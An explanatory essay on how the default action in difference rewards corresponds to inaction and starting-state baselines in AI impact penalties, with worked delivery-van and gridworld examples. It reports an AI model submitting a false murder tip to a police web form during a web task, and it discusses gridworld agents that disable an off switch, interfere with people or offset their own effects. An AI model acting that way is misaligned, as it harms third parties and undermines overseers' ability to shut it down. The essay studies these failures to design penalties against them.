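# Default actions in difference rewards and inaction baselines in AI impact measures

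## Difference rewards and impact penalties

A difference reward scores one member of a team of artificial agents. It is the team's score minus the score the team would have had if that member had contributed something else, or nothing. An impact measure quantifies how far an agent has disturbed its surroundings. It compares the actual world with another state, such as the world as it would have been if the agent had stayed idle, and the designer subtracts the result from the agent's reward. Both methods rely on a counterfactual, a state that may never have occurred, and a person has to choose it.

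On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site while assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

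The description of that task didn't distinguish the police form from any other form on the web. Unwanted changes of this kind are side effects, and impact measures are meant to discourage them without listing each one beforehand. Difference rewards were developed for a different problem.

### One score for a whole team

Difference rewards predate impact penalties. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked how to run a large system of learning agents, such as a constellation of communication satellites or the routers of a network, with little or no central control. A world utility, G, scores the behaviour of the whole group. Each agent learns by reinforcement, trying actions and shifting towards those that brought higher rewards. The designer must choose each agent's reward so that agents pursuing their own rewards also increase G.

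Rewarding every agent with G itself works badly in a large team, because so many other agents also affect G that the effect of any one agent's action is lost among theirs. Wolpert and Tumer describe this as a problem of signal and noise. Suppose a hundred delivery vans share the score G. On Monday G is 100, and it would have been 97 without van 7. On Tuesday van 7 finds a better route while several other vans try bad ones. G falls to 85, and it would have been 81 without van 7. If van 7 learns from G, its reward drops by 15 despite the better route, whereas a reward equal to its own contribution rises from 3 to 4.

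That contribution is the difference reward:

D_i = G(z) − G(z with agent i replaced by c_i)

Here z is the actions of all the agents, and c_i is the default action the designer substitutes for agent i's real one. The other agents' actions appear in both terms, so much of the noise they cause cancels.

Removing noise would be no use if it also changed what the agent was aiming at. Wolpert and Tumer therefore ask that a reward be *factored*: with everyone else held fixed, a change in the agent's own action must raise its reward exactly when it raises G. G is factored trivially. The difference reward is factored too, and the reason takes one line. Take two actions, a and b, that agent i might choose:

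D_i(a) − D_i(b) = G(a, others) − G(b, others)

The subtracted term depends on the default and the other agents' actions but not on the agent's own action, so it is the same for a and b and cancels when the two rewards are compared. Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that this holds for any fixed default the designer picks.

The argument assumes that the agent's action does not affect what the others do, but over time it may. A van that blocks a road on Monday changes where the other vans go on Tuesday. Wolpert and Tumer deal with this by clamping, which means setting every part of the system's history that the agent's state could affect to a fixed value. They prove that the resulting reward is factored. The clamped history need not be one that could happen. They consider this a strength because the designer can compute the reward from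 G and the actual history without modeling how the system would have unfolded.

Rewarding each agent for its own state alone would remove the other agents' influence on its reward, but the reward can then favour actions that lower G. Wolpert and Tumer give an example in which two agents each control one number and G is the product of the two. Suppose an agent's reward depends only on its own number and favours larger numbers. Raising that number raises G if the other agent's number is positive and lowers G if it is negative. The reward therefore has to depend somewhat on the other agents, and a designer generally has to balance reducing their influence on the reward against keeping the reward aligned with G.

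An experiment by Tumer and Wolpert shows that learning from a shared score can fail with only 100 agents. Each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the goal was to choose a set whose errors averaged out to nearly zero. Agents that learned from the shared score, G, had difficulty learning at all within the 200 steps allowed and did worse than a plain greedy search. Agents with a difference reward based on their expected behaviour beat the search, by a margin that grew to as much as a factor of twenty with 1,000 devices. The problem is artificial, with a known G and a yes-or-no choice for each agent.

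### What stands in for the agent

The literature uses three kinds of default. The first is the agent's absence. Wolpert and Tumer set the agent's part to zero and liken the result to the change in world utility if the agent "had never existed", hence the name *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film. The second is a fixed action that the agent could take. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) write the difference reward in this form in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* and call c_i the default action. The third is the agent's expected behaviour. The designer subtracts the average of G over the actions the agent was likely to take, which gives the *aristocrat utility*.

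Sometimes two of these coincide. In the problem of the faulty devices, an agent whose default is "leave my device out" has the same counterfactual as an absent agent. The two differ for a delivery van, because removing van 7 leaves one fewer vehicle on the road, whereas van 7 on its usual route still takes up space and delivers parcels.

*Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* states that the difference reward keeps its advantages when the default changes from zero to another fixed value. Castellini and colleagues, however, warn that choosing the default action can be problematic, and they use the aristocrat utility to avoid having to choose one. The two positions are compatible because, as the cancellation above shows, using a different fixed default does not change how the reward ranks the agent's actions, but it does affect how much of the other agents' noise remains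 in the reward.

Working out what G would have been under the default is also a practical problem, whichever default the designer chooses. Castellini and colleagues point out that it requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can be reset and run again with the default in place. Where the reward function is unknown, their method trains a neural network to predict the reward and uses its predictions for the counterfactual value.

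### A reward that leaves something out

Researchers using difference rewards assume that G includes everything that matters to the designer, and the difficulty is getting many agents to learn to maximize it. Impact measures are meant for cases where the designer may have left out something that matters.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why omissions are so likely. They split the reward an agent should have into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task. Designers can usually anticipate what matters for the task because they build the agent for it, but the environmental part would have to cover everything else that could go wrong. A penalty on large changes can roughly substitute for this missing part because people have already arranged most of the places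 they live and work in to suit themselves. However, it also penalizes large changes that are improvements.

Lindner and colleagues begin their history of the idea with a 2016 review of AI safety problems by Dario Amodei and others, which discussed penalising impact as a remedy for side effects. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the world with what it would have been if nobody had ever deployed the agent. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues separated the penalty into parts that a designer can choose independently.

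Two of their examples show what the penalty has to achieve. In one, an agent must get from A to B quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent must make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both agents would do something irreversible if left to their task reward, but only the vase is avoidable. A flat prohibition on irreversible changes would save the vase and rule out the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues instead charge for the change and let the task reward pay for it where the task is worth it. At each step the agent receives

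r − β · d(actual state; baseline state)

where r is the task reward, d is the deviation measure, which turns the gap between the two states into a number, and β sets how heavily that number counts. Suppose breaking the vase and breaking the eggs both have a deviation of 1, walking round the vase costs 2 units of reward, and the omelette earns 50. Any β between 2 and 50 then gives the behaviour one wants. Below 2 the vase breaks, and above 50 there is no omelette.

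The formula contains three separate decisions. One is the baseline state:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the agent was switched on.
- The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in had the agent done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in had the agent done nothing in place of its last action.

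"Doing nothing" here means taking a special action, the noop, which Krakovna and colleagues assume has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. Each baseline has its own failures. For instance, the starting state baseline can reward interference, where the agent prevents changes that people or nature would have caused. The inaction baseline can reward offsetting, where the agent undoes the effects of its own work.

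Choosing the scale β is a separate problem. For each penalty and each test environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance, measured by a function that encoded the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. This is a reasonable way to compare penalties in a small simulated world, but a designer who could write down such a function for the real world would have little need of an impact penalty. The good results therefore show how well the penalties can work with a well-chosen β, but not how to find that value.

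### Measuring the gap

The remaining decision is which deviation measure to use. A simple option, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, is to check whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Its weakness is that the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent can't get back, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one.

Their replacement, *relative reachability*, looks at all the states the world could be in. For each, it asks how easily the agent could get there from the baseline state and how easily from the actual one, and it averages the losses:

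d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

R(x; y) is the reachability of y from x. In a world without chance, the simplest version is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if not. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach. If a world has 200 possible states and an action cuts off 30 that were reachable from the baseline, the simple version gives a deviation of 0.15. Cutting off 60 would give 0.3, so the deviation now depends on how many states the action cuts off.

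Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated grid, where an agent had to push a box out of its way. It could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it to one side. With unreachability as the deviation measure, the agent chose the corner under all three baselines, because either push made it impossible to restore the original arrangement exactly. With relative reachability, it chose the safer push under all three. The fault therefore lay in the unreachability measure, and no choice of baseline could have fixed it.

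Alexander Turner and colleagues generalise the idea in a measure called *attainable utility*. It replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, each representing a goal the agent might have had. For each goal, it compares the most reward the agent could collect starting from the baseline state with the most it could collect starting from the actual state, then averages the differences. Breaking a vase counts as an impact because it changes how well an agent could do at goals that involve an intact vase.

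Both measures compare values in the baseline state with values in the actual state, then apply a summary function that determines which differences count. Let d now be one such difference, the baseline value minus the actual value. The function max(d, 0) counts only losses, while |d| counts gains and losses equally. The original form of relative reachability uses max(d, 0) and attainable utility uses |d|, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that either measure can use either function.

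The choice affected whether the agent disabled an off switch in another of their gridworlds, where the switch would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both prevented the agent from disabling the switch when they used |d|, but not when they used max(d, 0). This is probably because an agent that stays on can reach more states and collect more reward than one that has been shut down, so disabling the switch counts as a gain, which max(d, 0) does not penalize. However, |d| also penalizes improvements, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this can get in the way of desirable changes.

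### Helping an agent learn and holding it back

The off-switch result would make little sense as a criticism of a difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer wanted cooperating agents to learn faster, and they required the subtraction to preserve the ranking of each agent's actions under G. An impact penalty is useful only if it changes the ranking of actions under the task reward. If the action with the highest task reward always remained the best choice after the penalty, the agent would still break the vase.

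For the same reason, a factored reward does not protect against harms that G omits. Wolpert and Tumer say that in a factored system, an agent can raise its own reward while lowering other agents' rewards by any amount, so long as world utility does not fall. It can also harm people and things outside the team under the same condition. If the world utility for a group of web agents counted only completed forms, a difference reward with absence as the default would give an agent full credit for submitting a false tip through a police web form.

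## How each default corresponds to a baseline

A difference reward and an impact penalty each compare what happened with a counterfactual, and designers face the same choices when they construct it. Let z be the actual history of the world, meaning every action and every state from the start, and let z′ be the counterfactual history. Let s_t and s′_t be the states that these histories reach at step t. The two methods then calculate

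difference reward = G(z) − G(z′)

impact penalty = β · d(s_t; s′_t)

To define z′, the designer chooses what replaces the agent, the step k from which the replacement applies, and what happens to everything else. The designer can either hold the other agents and nature to what they actually did, or rerun the world from step k and let them respond. These two options give the histories hold(c, k) and replay(c, k), respectively, where c replaces the agent from step k.

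An example shows how far apart the results can be. A depot contains 10 parcels when van 7 starts work. At the beginning of each hour, van 8 collects up to six of the parcels there. During the hour, a customer leaves one parcel and van 7 brings four. The stock falls by one parcel an hour, reaching 7 after three hours.

### Replaying the world

Suppose van 7 had taken the noop in all three hours. Van 8 would have collected six parcels in the first hour but found only five in the second and one in the third. The depot would have ended with one parcel. This history is replay(noop, 0), and its final state is the usual inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues used in their gridworlds.

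If the first two hours stay as they were and van 7 idles only in the third, the depot starts that hour with 8 parcels. Van 8 takes six and the customer leaves one, so 3 remain. Because the noop replaces only the last action, this history is replay(noop, t − 1), and its final state is the stepwise inaction baseline. At the end of the first hour, the two baselines are the same because the agent has taken only one action.

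The stepwise baseline closely resembles a single-step difference reward whose default action is the noop. Over one step, it doesn't matter whether the designer holds the other agents fixed or lets them respond, because van 8 has already made its collection when van 7 arrives, and agents that act at the same moment can't react to each other until the next step. Both methods therefore compare the actual world with the same counterfactual, although consequences that appear later need separate treatment.

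*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) separates the choice of what the agent does by default from the choice of when that behavior starts. It defines a *baseline policy*, a rule for the agent's default behavior, which need not be the noop. The policy runs from the beginning of the episode in the "initial mode" and from the previous state in the "stepwise mode". Any fixed default action from the literature on difference rewards could serve as the baseline policy in either mode.

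In an older form of the inaction baseline, replay(absent, 0) in the notation above, the agent was never switched on. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015; later papers cite it as 2017) describes a way to make "never switched on" a definite event. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. One can then compare the probable state of the world if the signal gets through with its probable state if it doesn't.

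An absent agent and an idle one may leave the world in different states. An idle van 7, for instance, might block the loading bay. People may also react differently to an absent agent than to an idle one. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if the AI failed to start, its designers would probably notice and try again, so the baseline would include their response to the failure. They suggest putting the AI in a sealed box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. The box is meant to remove differences caused by the AI's mere existence, and the penalty is meant to limit those caused by its decisions.

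Comparing the two cases by conditional probability can also pick up differences that the AI did not cause. If the gas interrupted more signals in hot weather, for example, the worlds without the AI would tend to be hotter. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a causal comparison might be better, but use conditional probability for simplicity. The noop avoids both problems where it exists. However, Krakovna and colleagues observe in the 2020 paper that switching an agent off is hard to express as a policy when the environment has no ready-made noop.

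### Clamping without a replay

Wolpert and Tumer's difference rewards don't use the replay. The simplest way to compute them without it would be hold(absent, 0), which deletes van 7's deliveries and leaves everything else as it happened. Van 8 collected 18 parcels over the three hours and the customer dropped off three, so the depot would end with 10 + 3 − 18 = −5 parcels, meaning that van 8 would have collected five parcels that nobody brought.

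Deleting only van 7's deliveries leaves negative stock, and it also produces a reward that isn't factored. Suppose G is the number of parcels that van 8 collects, which is 18 if van 7 makes its deliveries and 12 if it makes none. Deleting the deliveries doesn't change van 8's collections, so the designer subtracts 18 in the first case and 12 in the second. Van 7's reward is zero either way, even though its deliveries raise G by six.

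This is why Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, clamp everything that the agent's state could affect. They call this part of the history the agent's *effect set*. It includes the agent's own later states and those of any other agents it influences. They set all of it to zero and leave the rest of the history alone. If E is the effect set and CL_E(z) is the history after clamping, the reward is

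G(z) − G(CL_E(z))

To see that this reward is factored, suppose the agent could choose a or b, leading to histories z_a and z_b. By the definition of the effect set E, the two histories can differ only in entries in E. Clamping overwrites those entries with the same fixed values, so CL_E(z_a) and CL_E(z_b) are identical. The subtracted terms are therefore equal and cancel, as they do with a fixed default action.

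In the depot, suppose van 7 decides at the start whether to deliver in all three hours or not at all. Its effect set contains its own deliveries, the stock after each hour and van 8's collections in the second and third hours. Van 8's first collection is outside the set because it happens before van 7 brings anything. After clamping, only the six parcels from that first collection remain in G.

| Van 7's choice | G | Reward, only van 7 clamped | Reward, effect set clamped | Reward, world replayed with van 7 idle |
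|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 18 | 18 − 18 = 0 | 18 − 6 = 12 | 18 − 12 = 6 |
| Don't deliver | 12 | 12 − 12 = 0 | 12 − 6 = 6 | 12 − 12 = 0 |

When the effect set is clamped, van 7's delivery raises the reward by six, the same amount it raises G. A replay gives the same result because van 7 is idle in the replayed history, regardless of what it actually did. Clamping only van 7 fails because van 7's influence on van 8 stays in the subtracted term.

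Clamping lets the designer avoid a replay, which Wolpert and Tumer call "a crucial strength", but it requires a list of what belongs to the effect set, which can be hard to draw up. To make an exact list for their simulated data network, they would have had to know whether packets would have reached a particular router if an earlier router had sent them another way. They avoided the question by clamping all traffic bound for the same destination in the same short period, including traffic at distant routers. They also ignored any influence through the other routers' learning or observations of the network.

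They describe the resulting estimate as rather poor, but it was good enough to be useful. Routers that sent packets along the lowest-cost path for those packets had costs per packet as much as 32% higher than the learning routers, even though they had exact information about the load on the network and the learning routers did not. The result comes from one simulated network, so it shows that an approximate effect set can work, but not how rough the approximation can be elsewhere.

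An agent with little influence on the others needs less clamping. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, simulated 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar that was best when neither empty nor crowded. They judged that an agent's choice mainly affected its own later choices, and clamped only those. They recorded each choice as seven numbers, with a 1 for the chosen night and 0 for the others. Clamping replaced these with seven zeros, which represents visiting on no night, an option the agents did not have. When all nights counted equally, agents that learned from the shared score took 6,500 weeks to settle, more than thirty times as long as agents with the clamped reward.

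### Freezing the whole world

A designer who is unsure about the effect set can clamp more than it contains, and the reward will still be factored. Wolpert and Tumer state this as a generalisation of their theorem, and the proof above covers it: two histories that are identical after clamping E stay identical after clamping something else as well. But clamping more slows learning, because the more of the other agents' behaviour the designer removes from the subtracted term, the less of their noise cancels.

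In the extreme case, the designer clamps everything in the world to its starting value, and the counterfactual is the starting-state baseline. This would be pointless as a difference reward, because G(z′) is then a constant and subtracting it leaves the reward exactly as noisy as G.

In the depot, the starting state has 10 parcels. Neither removing van 7 nor idling it leaves 10 parcels. Replacing it with a van that brought five parcels an hour would keep the stock at 10, but van 8 would still have driven off with 18 parcels, whereas in the starting state nobody has moved any. Reaching the starting state requires stopping van 8 and the customer as well as van 7, so the starting-state baseline doesn't correspond to any replacement of the agent alone.

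The starting-state and inaction baselines coincide if the world changes only through the agent, because any number of noops then leaves the starting state as it is. The gridworld in which an agent pushes a box out of its way is one such world, since the box moves only when the agent pushes it. Krakovna and colleagues report that the two baselines are the same there. The stepwise baseline still differs, because in such a world it is the state before the agent's last action.

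### Why an impact measure needs a possible world

G is a formula, so it can return a value even for impossible cases, such as a depot with −5 parcels or a visit to the bar on no night. Relative reachability and attainable utility need a baseline state that can exist, because nobody can work out what an agent could reach or earn from one that can't. A designer who borrowed clamping for an impact measure would first have to check that the clamped state was possible.

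Even a clamped state that is possible may be the wrong baseline for judging side effects. With the effect set clamped, van 7's reward for delivering is 12 parcels, although van 8 would have collected six of those without it. The extra six don't affect van 7's choice under a difference reward, because it gets them whichever action it chooses. An impact measure, however, depends on what van 8 would have done in van 7's absence, and the clamped history contains only the zeros that the designer put there. Similarly, if a cleaning robot wakes a neighbour at five in the morning, the neighbour's whole day may belong to the robot's effect set. Comparing that day with one set to zero would not show how it would have gone if the neighbour had slept.

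Holding the other agents' actions fixed can still help explain how an effect came about. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits the effect of one agent's action into a part that passes through agents' later actions and a part that passes through changes in the state. It isolates the second part by fixing all later actions at their actual values. In the depot, van 7's deliveries add 12 parcels to the final stock if van 8's collections stay fixed (7 against −5), but only 6 if van 8 can respond (7 against 1), because the deliveries led van 8 to collect 6 more parcels.

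*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) reports that, in its experiments, much of an action's effect often came through other agents' behaviour. In such settings, fixing the other agents' actions at what they actually did would badly misstate how much the agent changed the world.

A replay gives the missing responses, but the designer needs some way to run the world again, which can be realistic with software agents. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that in some teams of language-model agents, the recorded trace is the complete state of the system. The designer can then change an agent's action and run everything that follows, including the other agents' responses. This removes much of the practical reason for clamping in those teams, but it doesn't help with a depot or a sleeping neighbour.

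### The same random events in both worlds

Nothing in the depot example was random, so it left open how a replay should treat chance events. Krakovna and colleagues discuss this question in an appendix to the 2020 paper. In their example, an agent stands idle in a room with a vase. A human walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks the vase over. The agent should leave the human alone in those cases, and it should also avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. Both requirements depend on what would have happened on that particular occasion, so the baseline should not be an average over all occasions.

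Suppose the deviation is 1 when the vase is broken in one world and intact in the other, and 0 otherwise. If the baseline world's random events are sampled separately, the two worlds differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 even when the agent does nothing in either. The agent would then receive an average penalty of 0.18β for chance differences in the human's behavior. If both worlds have the same random events, the inactive agent's penalty is zero.

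In a simulation, the designer can do this by reusing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random events. Krakovna and colleagues suggest refining the definition of interference along these lines, but say it is unclear how to do so outside simulations.

Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, apply the idea to language models that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. An episode may include several searches before the answer, and the designer wants to know which decision was responsible for the result. Their method changes one decision, reruns the rest of the episode and compares the two outcomes. Because a language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, the method ties every random draw to the episode, turn, line and position where the model uses it. Later turns therefore use the same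 draws even if the new search query is longer than the original.

Matching the draws cut the share of decisions that received credit with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. With the smaller of two models, the method averaged 42.7% correct answers on seven benchmarks, versus 40.3% for a comparable method that used independent draws and generated the same amount of text. The method requires a search tool and a grader that always give the same response to the same input, either on their own or through stored responses.

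Poorly matched random draws can slow learning with a difference reward, but Surio and colleagues prove that their estimate of a decision's credit is still right on average, since good and bad luck cancel over many comparisons. Luck doesn't cancel in an impact penalty because the deviation is never negative. Every chance mismatch adds to the total, as it did for the idle agent and the vase, so random events can change the average penalty.

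In theory, clamping avoids the problem. Wolpert and Tumer treat the world as deterministic and put every source of noise into a single "environment node" that nobody observes directly. As long as the agent doesn't influence that node, it is outside the effect set, and the clamped history contains the same random events as the real one.

When other agents respond in a replay, holding chance fixed also requires knowing how chance enters their decisions. Suppose a driver turns left half the time, whether or not van 7 blocks the road. The driver may be ignoring the van, or may always turn the opposite way from how they would have turned without it. Records of how often the driver turns left can't distinguish these cases, yet they give different answers about what would have happened this morning. *Agent-Specific Effects* shows that such counterfactuals cannot in general be recovered from data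 without a further assumption about the noise, and it provides one that is sufficient.

Matching the random events does not keep two worlds close together either. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Even with all other events matched, the AI changes the result, because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob. They think this should still count as low impact, because many other trivial events could have had the same effect. They therefore compare how probable various outcomes are with and without the AI, using a huge list of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

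Comparing probabilities handles the breakfast example, but it can miss changes that balance out. Suppose the human would break the vase 10% of the time, and the agent always catches it but breaks it in one ninth of the remaining cases. The vase would still break 10% of the time, but comparing matched events would show that the agent changed the outcome in one case out of five. A designer has to decide which error matters more in their setting, and outside a simulation, comparing probabilities may be the only feasible option.

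### The definitions side by side

Two defaults from difference rewards have no counterpart among the standard baselines. Effect-set clamping replaces everything the agent influences with a fixed value, and the aristocrat utility averages over the actions the agent was likely to take. The inaction baselines instead assume the agent is inactive or absent, and the starting-state baseline keeps the world as it was at the start. In the table, "replayed" means other agents and nature respond to the change, and "held fixed" means they do what they did in the actual history.

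| What replaces the agent | From when | Everything else | As a difference reward | As an impact baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the agent is absent | The start | Replayed | Removal of the agent, with a replay | Inaction baseline, "never switched on" form |
| The noop at every step | The start | Replayed | Noop as default action throughout | Inaction baseline, usual form |
| One noop | The last action | Replayed for one step | One-step reward with the noop as default action | Stepwise inaction baseline |
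| The agent's starting state | The start | Frozen at its starting state | World utility minus a constant | Starting-state baseline |
| A fixed value, usually zero | The action being scored | Clamped where the agent influences it, held fixed elsewhere | Wonderful life utility with effect-set clamping | No standard counterpart |
| The agent's probable actions, averaged | The action being scored | Held fixed or replayed | Aristocrat utility | No standard counterpart |

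## When the default changes what the agent prefers

On the Tuesday when van 7 found its better route, world utility was 85, and it would have been 81 without the van. Suppose it would have been 84 if van 7 had kept to its usual route. With absence as the default, van 7's difference reward is 4 for the better route and 3 for the usual one. With the usual route as the default, the reward is 1 for the better route and 0 for the usual one. Under either default, the better route earns 1 more than the usual one, which equals the difference in G.

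The subtracted term doesn't have to describe a default. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form as G(z) − D, where D is any function of the other agents' moves, and notes that every such reward is factored. For a single choice, D therefore affects only how easily the agent learns the best action. Wolpert and Tumer report that their agents outperform agents that learn from G over a wide range of clamping values.

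An impact penalty can have the same property. For now, let the harm in a state be a single number h, and let d be the harm after the agent's action minus the harm after the default. A *signed penalty* charges β · d, so the agent pays for doing more harm than the default and earns a bonus for doing less. If c is the default action, the total for action a is

r(a) − β · [h(a) − h(c)] = [r(a) − β · h(a)] + β · h(c)

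The last term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice.

### Bending the difference

Relative reachability and attainable utility use max(d, 0) or |d| instead of the signed difference d. Both functions bend where the agent does exactly as much harm as the default, so changing the default moves the bend.

A small calculation shows the effect. An agent chooses once among three actions. A earns a reward of 10 and does 3 units of harm, B earns 8 and does 1, and C earns 5 and does none. With β = 2, the totals are:

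| Penalty | Default's harm | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, d | 1 | 6 | 8 | 7 | B |
| Signed, d | 3 | 10 | 12 | 11 | B |
| max(d, 0) | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 | B |
| max(d, 0) | 3 | 10 | 8 | 5 | A |
| \|d\| | 1 | 6 | 8 | 3 | B |
| \|d\| | 3 | 10 | 4 | −1 | A |

Under the signed penalty, the agent chooses B whatever the default, since a more harmful default adds the same amount to all three totals. Under max(d, 0), harm up to the default's level is not penalized, so when the default does 3 units of harm, A keeps its full reward of 10 and the agent chooses it. Under |d|, A also has no penalty with this default, but B loses 4 points for being 2 units *less* harmful than the default. As the default's harm rises from 1 to 3 units, the agent therefore switches from B to A earlier under |d|, at 1.5 units, than under max(d, 0), at 2.

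To keep the default from affecting any comparison between actions, whatever the task rewards, the gap between two actions' penalties must stay the same when the default's harm changes. Among continuous summary functions, only straight lines have that property, so a smoother curve wouldn't solve the problem.

### Adding up the penalties over time

Most agents act more than once, and then the question is whether the agent's earlier actions can change the baseline. They can't change the inaction baseline, which comes from a replay in which the agent was idle from the start. Write s_t for the actual state at step t and s′_t for the baseline state. With a signed penalty, the agent's total is

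Σ (r_t − β · [h(s_t) − h(s′_t)]) = Σ [r_t − β · h(s_t)] + β · Σ h(s′_t)

The last sum is the same for every policy, or rule for choosing actions, so a signed penalty against the inaction baseline ranks policies exactly as a penalty on harm with no baseline does. This still holds when outcomes are random, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. It also holds when later steps are discounted, meaning given less weight.

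The derivation assumes that every policy runs for the same number of steps, but in several of the gridworlds that Krakovna and colleagues used, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal. If the baseline harm is 1 at every step and β is 2, each extra step raises the agent's total by 2 relative to a plain penalty on harm, so the agent may gain by delaying the end of the episode. Summing the baseline term over a fixed number of steps would remove that incentive.

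The stepwise baseline branches off from the agent's own previous state, so past actions do affect it. The result is simplest in a static world, where nothing changes except through the agent and the baseline at each step is therefore just the previous state. Without discounting, the signed differences over T steps add up to

[h(s_1) − h(s_0)] + [h(s_2) − h(s_1)] + … + [h(s_T) − h(s_{T−1})] = h(s_T) − h(s_0)

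The choice of baseline can change the agent's preferences even when the penalty is signed. Under the stepwise baseline, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total penalty depends only on the harm that remains at the end. Suppose the agent breaks a vase at the first of ten steps and repairs it at the last, and a broken vase counts as 1 unit of harm. The total penalty is 9β under the inaction baseline, because the vase is broken for nine steps, and zero under the stepwise baseline. With β = 1, a shortcut worth 5 points that requires breaking and repairing the vase is therefore worth taking under the stepwise baseline but not under the inaction baseline.

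Discounting narrows the gap. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before and the episode never ends, the stepwise differences add up to

(1 − γ) · [h(s_1) + γ · h(s_2) + γ² · h(s_3) + …] − h(s_0)

This is the plain penalty on harm again, scaled down by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a β of 100 against the stepwise baseline produces the same ranking as a β of 1 against the inaction baseline.

When the world also changes by itself, the terms no longer cancel, and difference rewards have the same problem. Suppose G counts deliveries over two hours. In the first hour, van 7 can either deliver one parcel itself or bring ten to the depot, where van 8 will collect and deliver them in the second hour whatever van 7 does in that hour. Stocking the depot gives a G of 10, and delivering the single parcel gives 1. Van 7's reward is the sum of a separate difference reward for each hour, with the noop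 as the default. Stocking the depot earns 0 in the first hour and 10 − 10 = 0 in the second, because van 8 would make its ten deliveries even if van 7 stood idle in that hour. The single delivery earns 1 in the first hour and 0 in the second, so van 7 prefers it.

The same arithmetic applies to harm if the ten parcels spoil in the second hour instead. A signed stepwise penalty is zero for damage that appears an hour after its cause, unless the deviation measure also includes future effects.

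Castellini and colleagues add up one-step difference rewards in this way, with the aristocrat utility in place of the noop. They offer a proof that subtracting the sum does not, on average, change the direction in which learning moves an agent's policy. The proof assumes that the whole sum is independent of the agent's current action. This holds for the current step, but the later terms depend on states that the action helped bring about. In the depot, averaging over van 7's probable actions leaves the second hour's score at zero, and the first hour still favours the single delivery, so learning wrongly pushes van 7 towards that delivery.

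Castellini and colleagues proposed their method as an alternative to Counterfactual Multiagent Policy Gradients, which compares estimated long-run total rewards instead of one-step rewards. That earlier method subtracts a term that depends only on the current state and the other agents' current actions, so the subtraction doesn't change which actions the agent prefers. However, Castellini and colleagues point out that the long-run totals are hard to learn, particularly with more than a few agents.

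### Why impact measures bend the difference

With a signed penalty against the inaction baseline, the designer wouldn't have to worry about what the default does. The main argument against such a penalty is that it encourages interference. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues consider a world with two states. By default the world moves from the first state to the second and can't return, but the agent can hold it in the first. The agent also gets a reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach one of the states. Holding the world in the first state keeps both tasks possible. With γ = 0.9, the agent prefers to hold it there unless the task of reaching the second state is at least ten times as likely as the other. If, in the second state, a person has eaten their lunch, the agent has a reason to take the lunch away.

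Subtracting the idle world's score would not help, since it would leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues cap the reward instead. Let V be how easily the agent could complete a future task from the actual state, and V′ how easily it could do so from the baseline state. In a world without chance, their modified reward for the task is min(V, V′), which equals V′ − max(V′ − V, 0). Since V′ doesn't depend on what the agent does, this creates the same incentives as penalizing losses with max(d, 0). The agent can't get more reward than it could have got in the idle world, so it gains nothing by saving the lunch. They prove that with this cap, when there is no task reward, no policy scores higher than the default one.

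They also tested the cap in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode, and with one it never did. When a neural network estimated the values, adding the baseline reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05. The test is tiny, but it isolates the effect of the cap because both agents received a reward for preserving future tasks.

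Under |d|, the agent has no reason to interfere either, because the penalty is smallest when the actual and baseline states have the same values. A signed penalty rewards interference because it keeps falling as the agent improves on the default. To stop rewarding improvements, a designer has to choose a point beyond which improvements no longer reduce the penalty, and these functions put that point at the default. The bend there removes the incentive to interfere, but it also makes the agent's preferences depend on the default.

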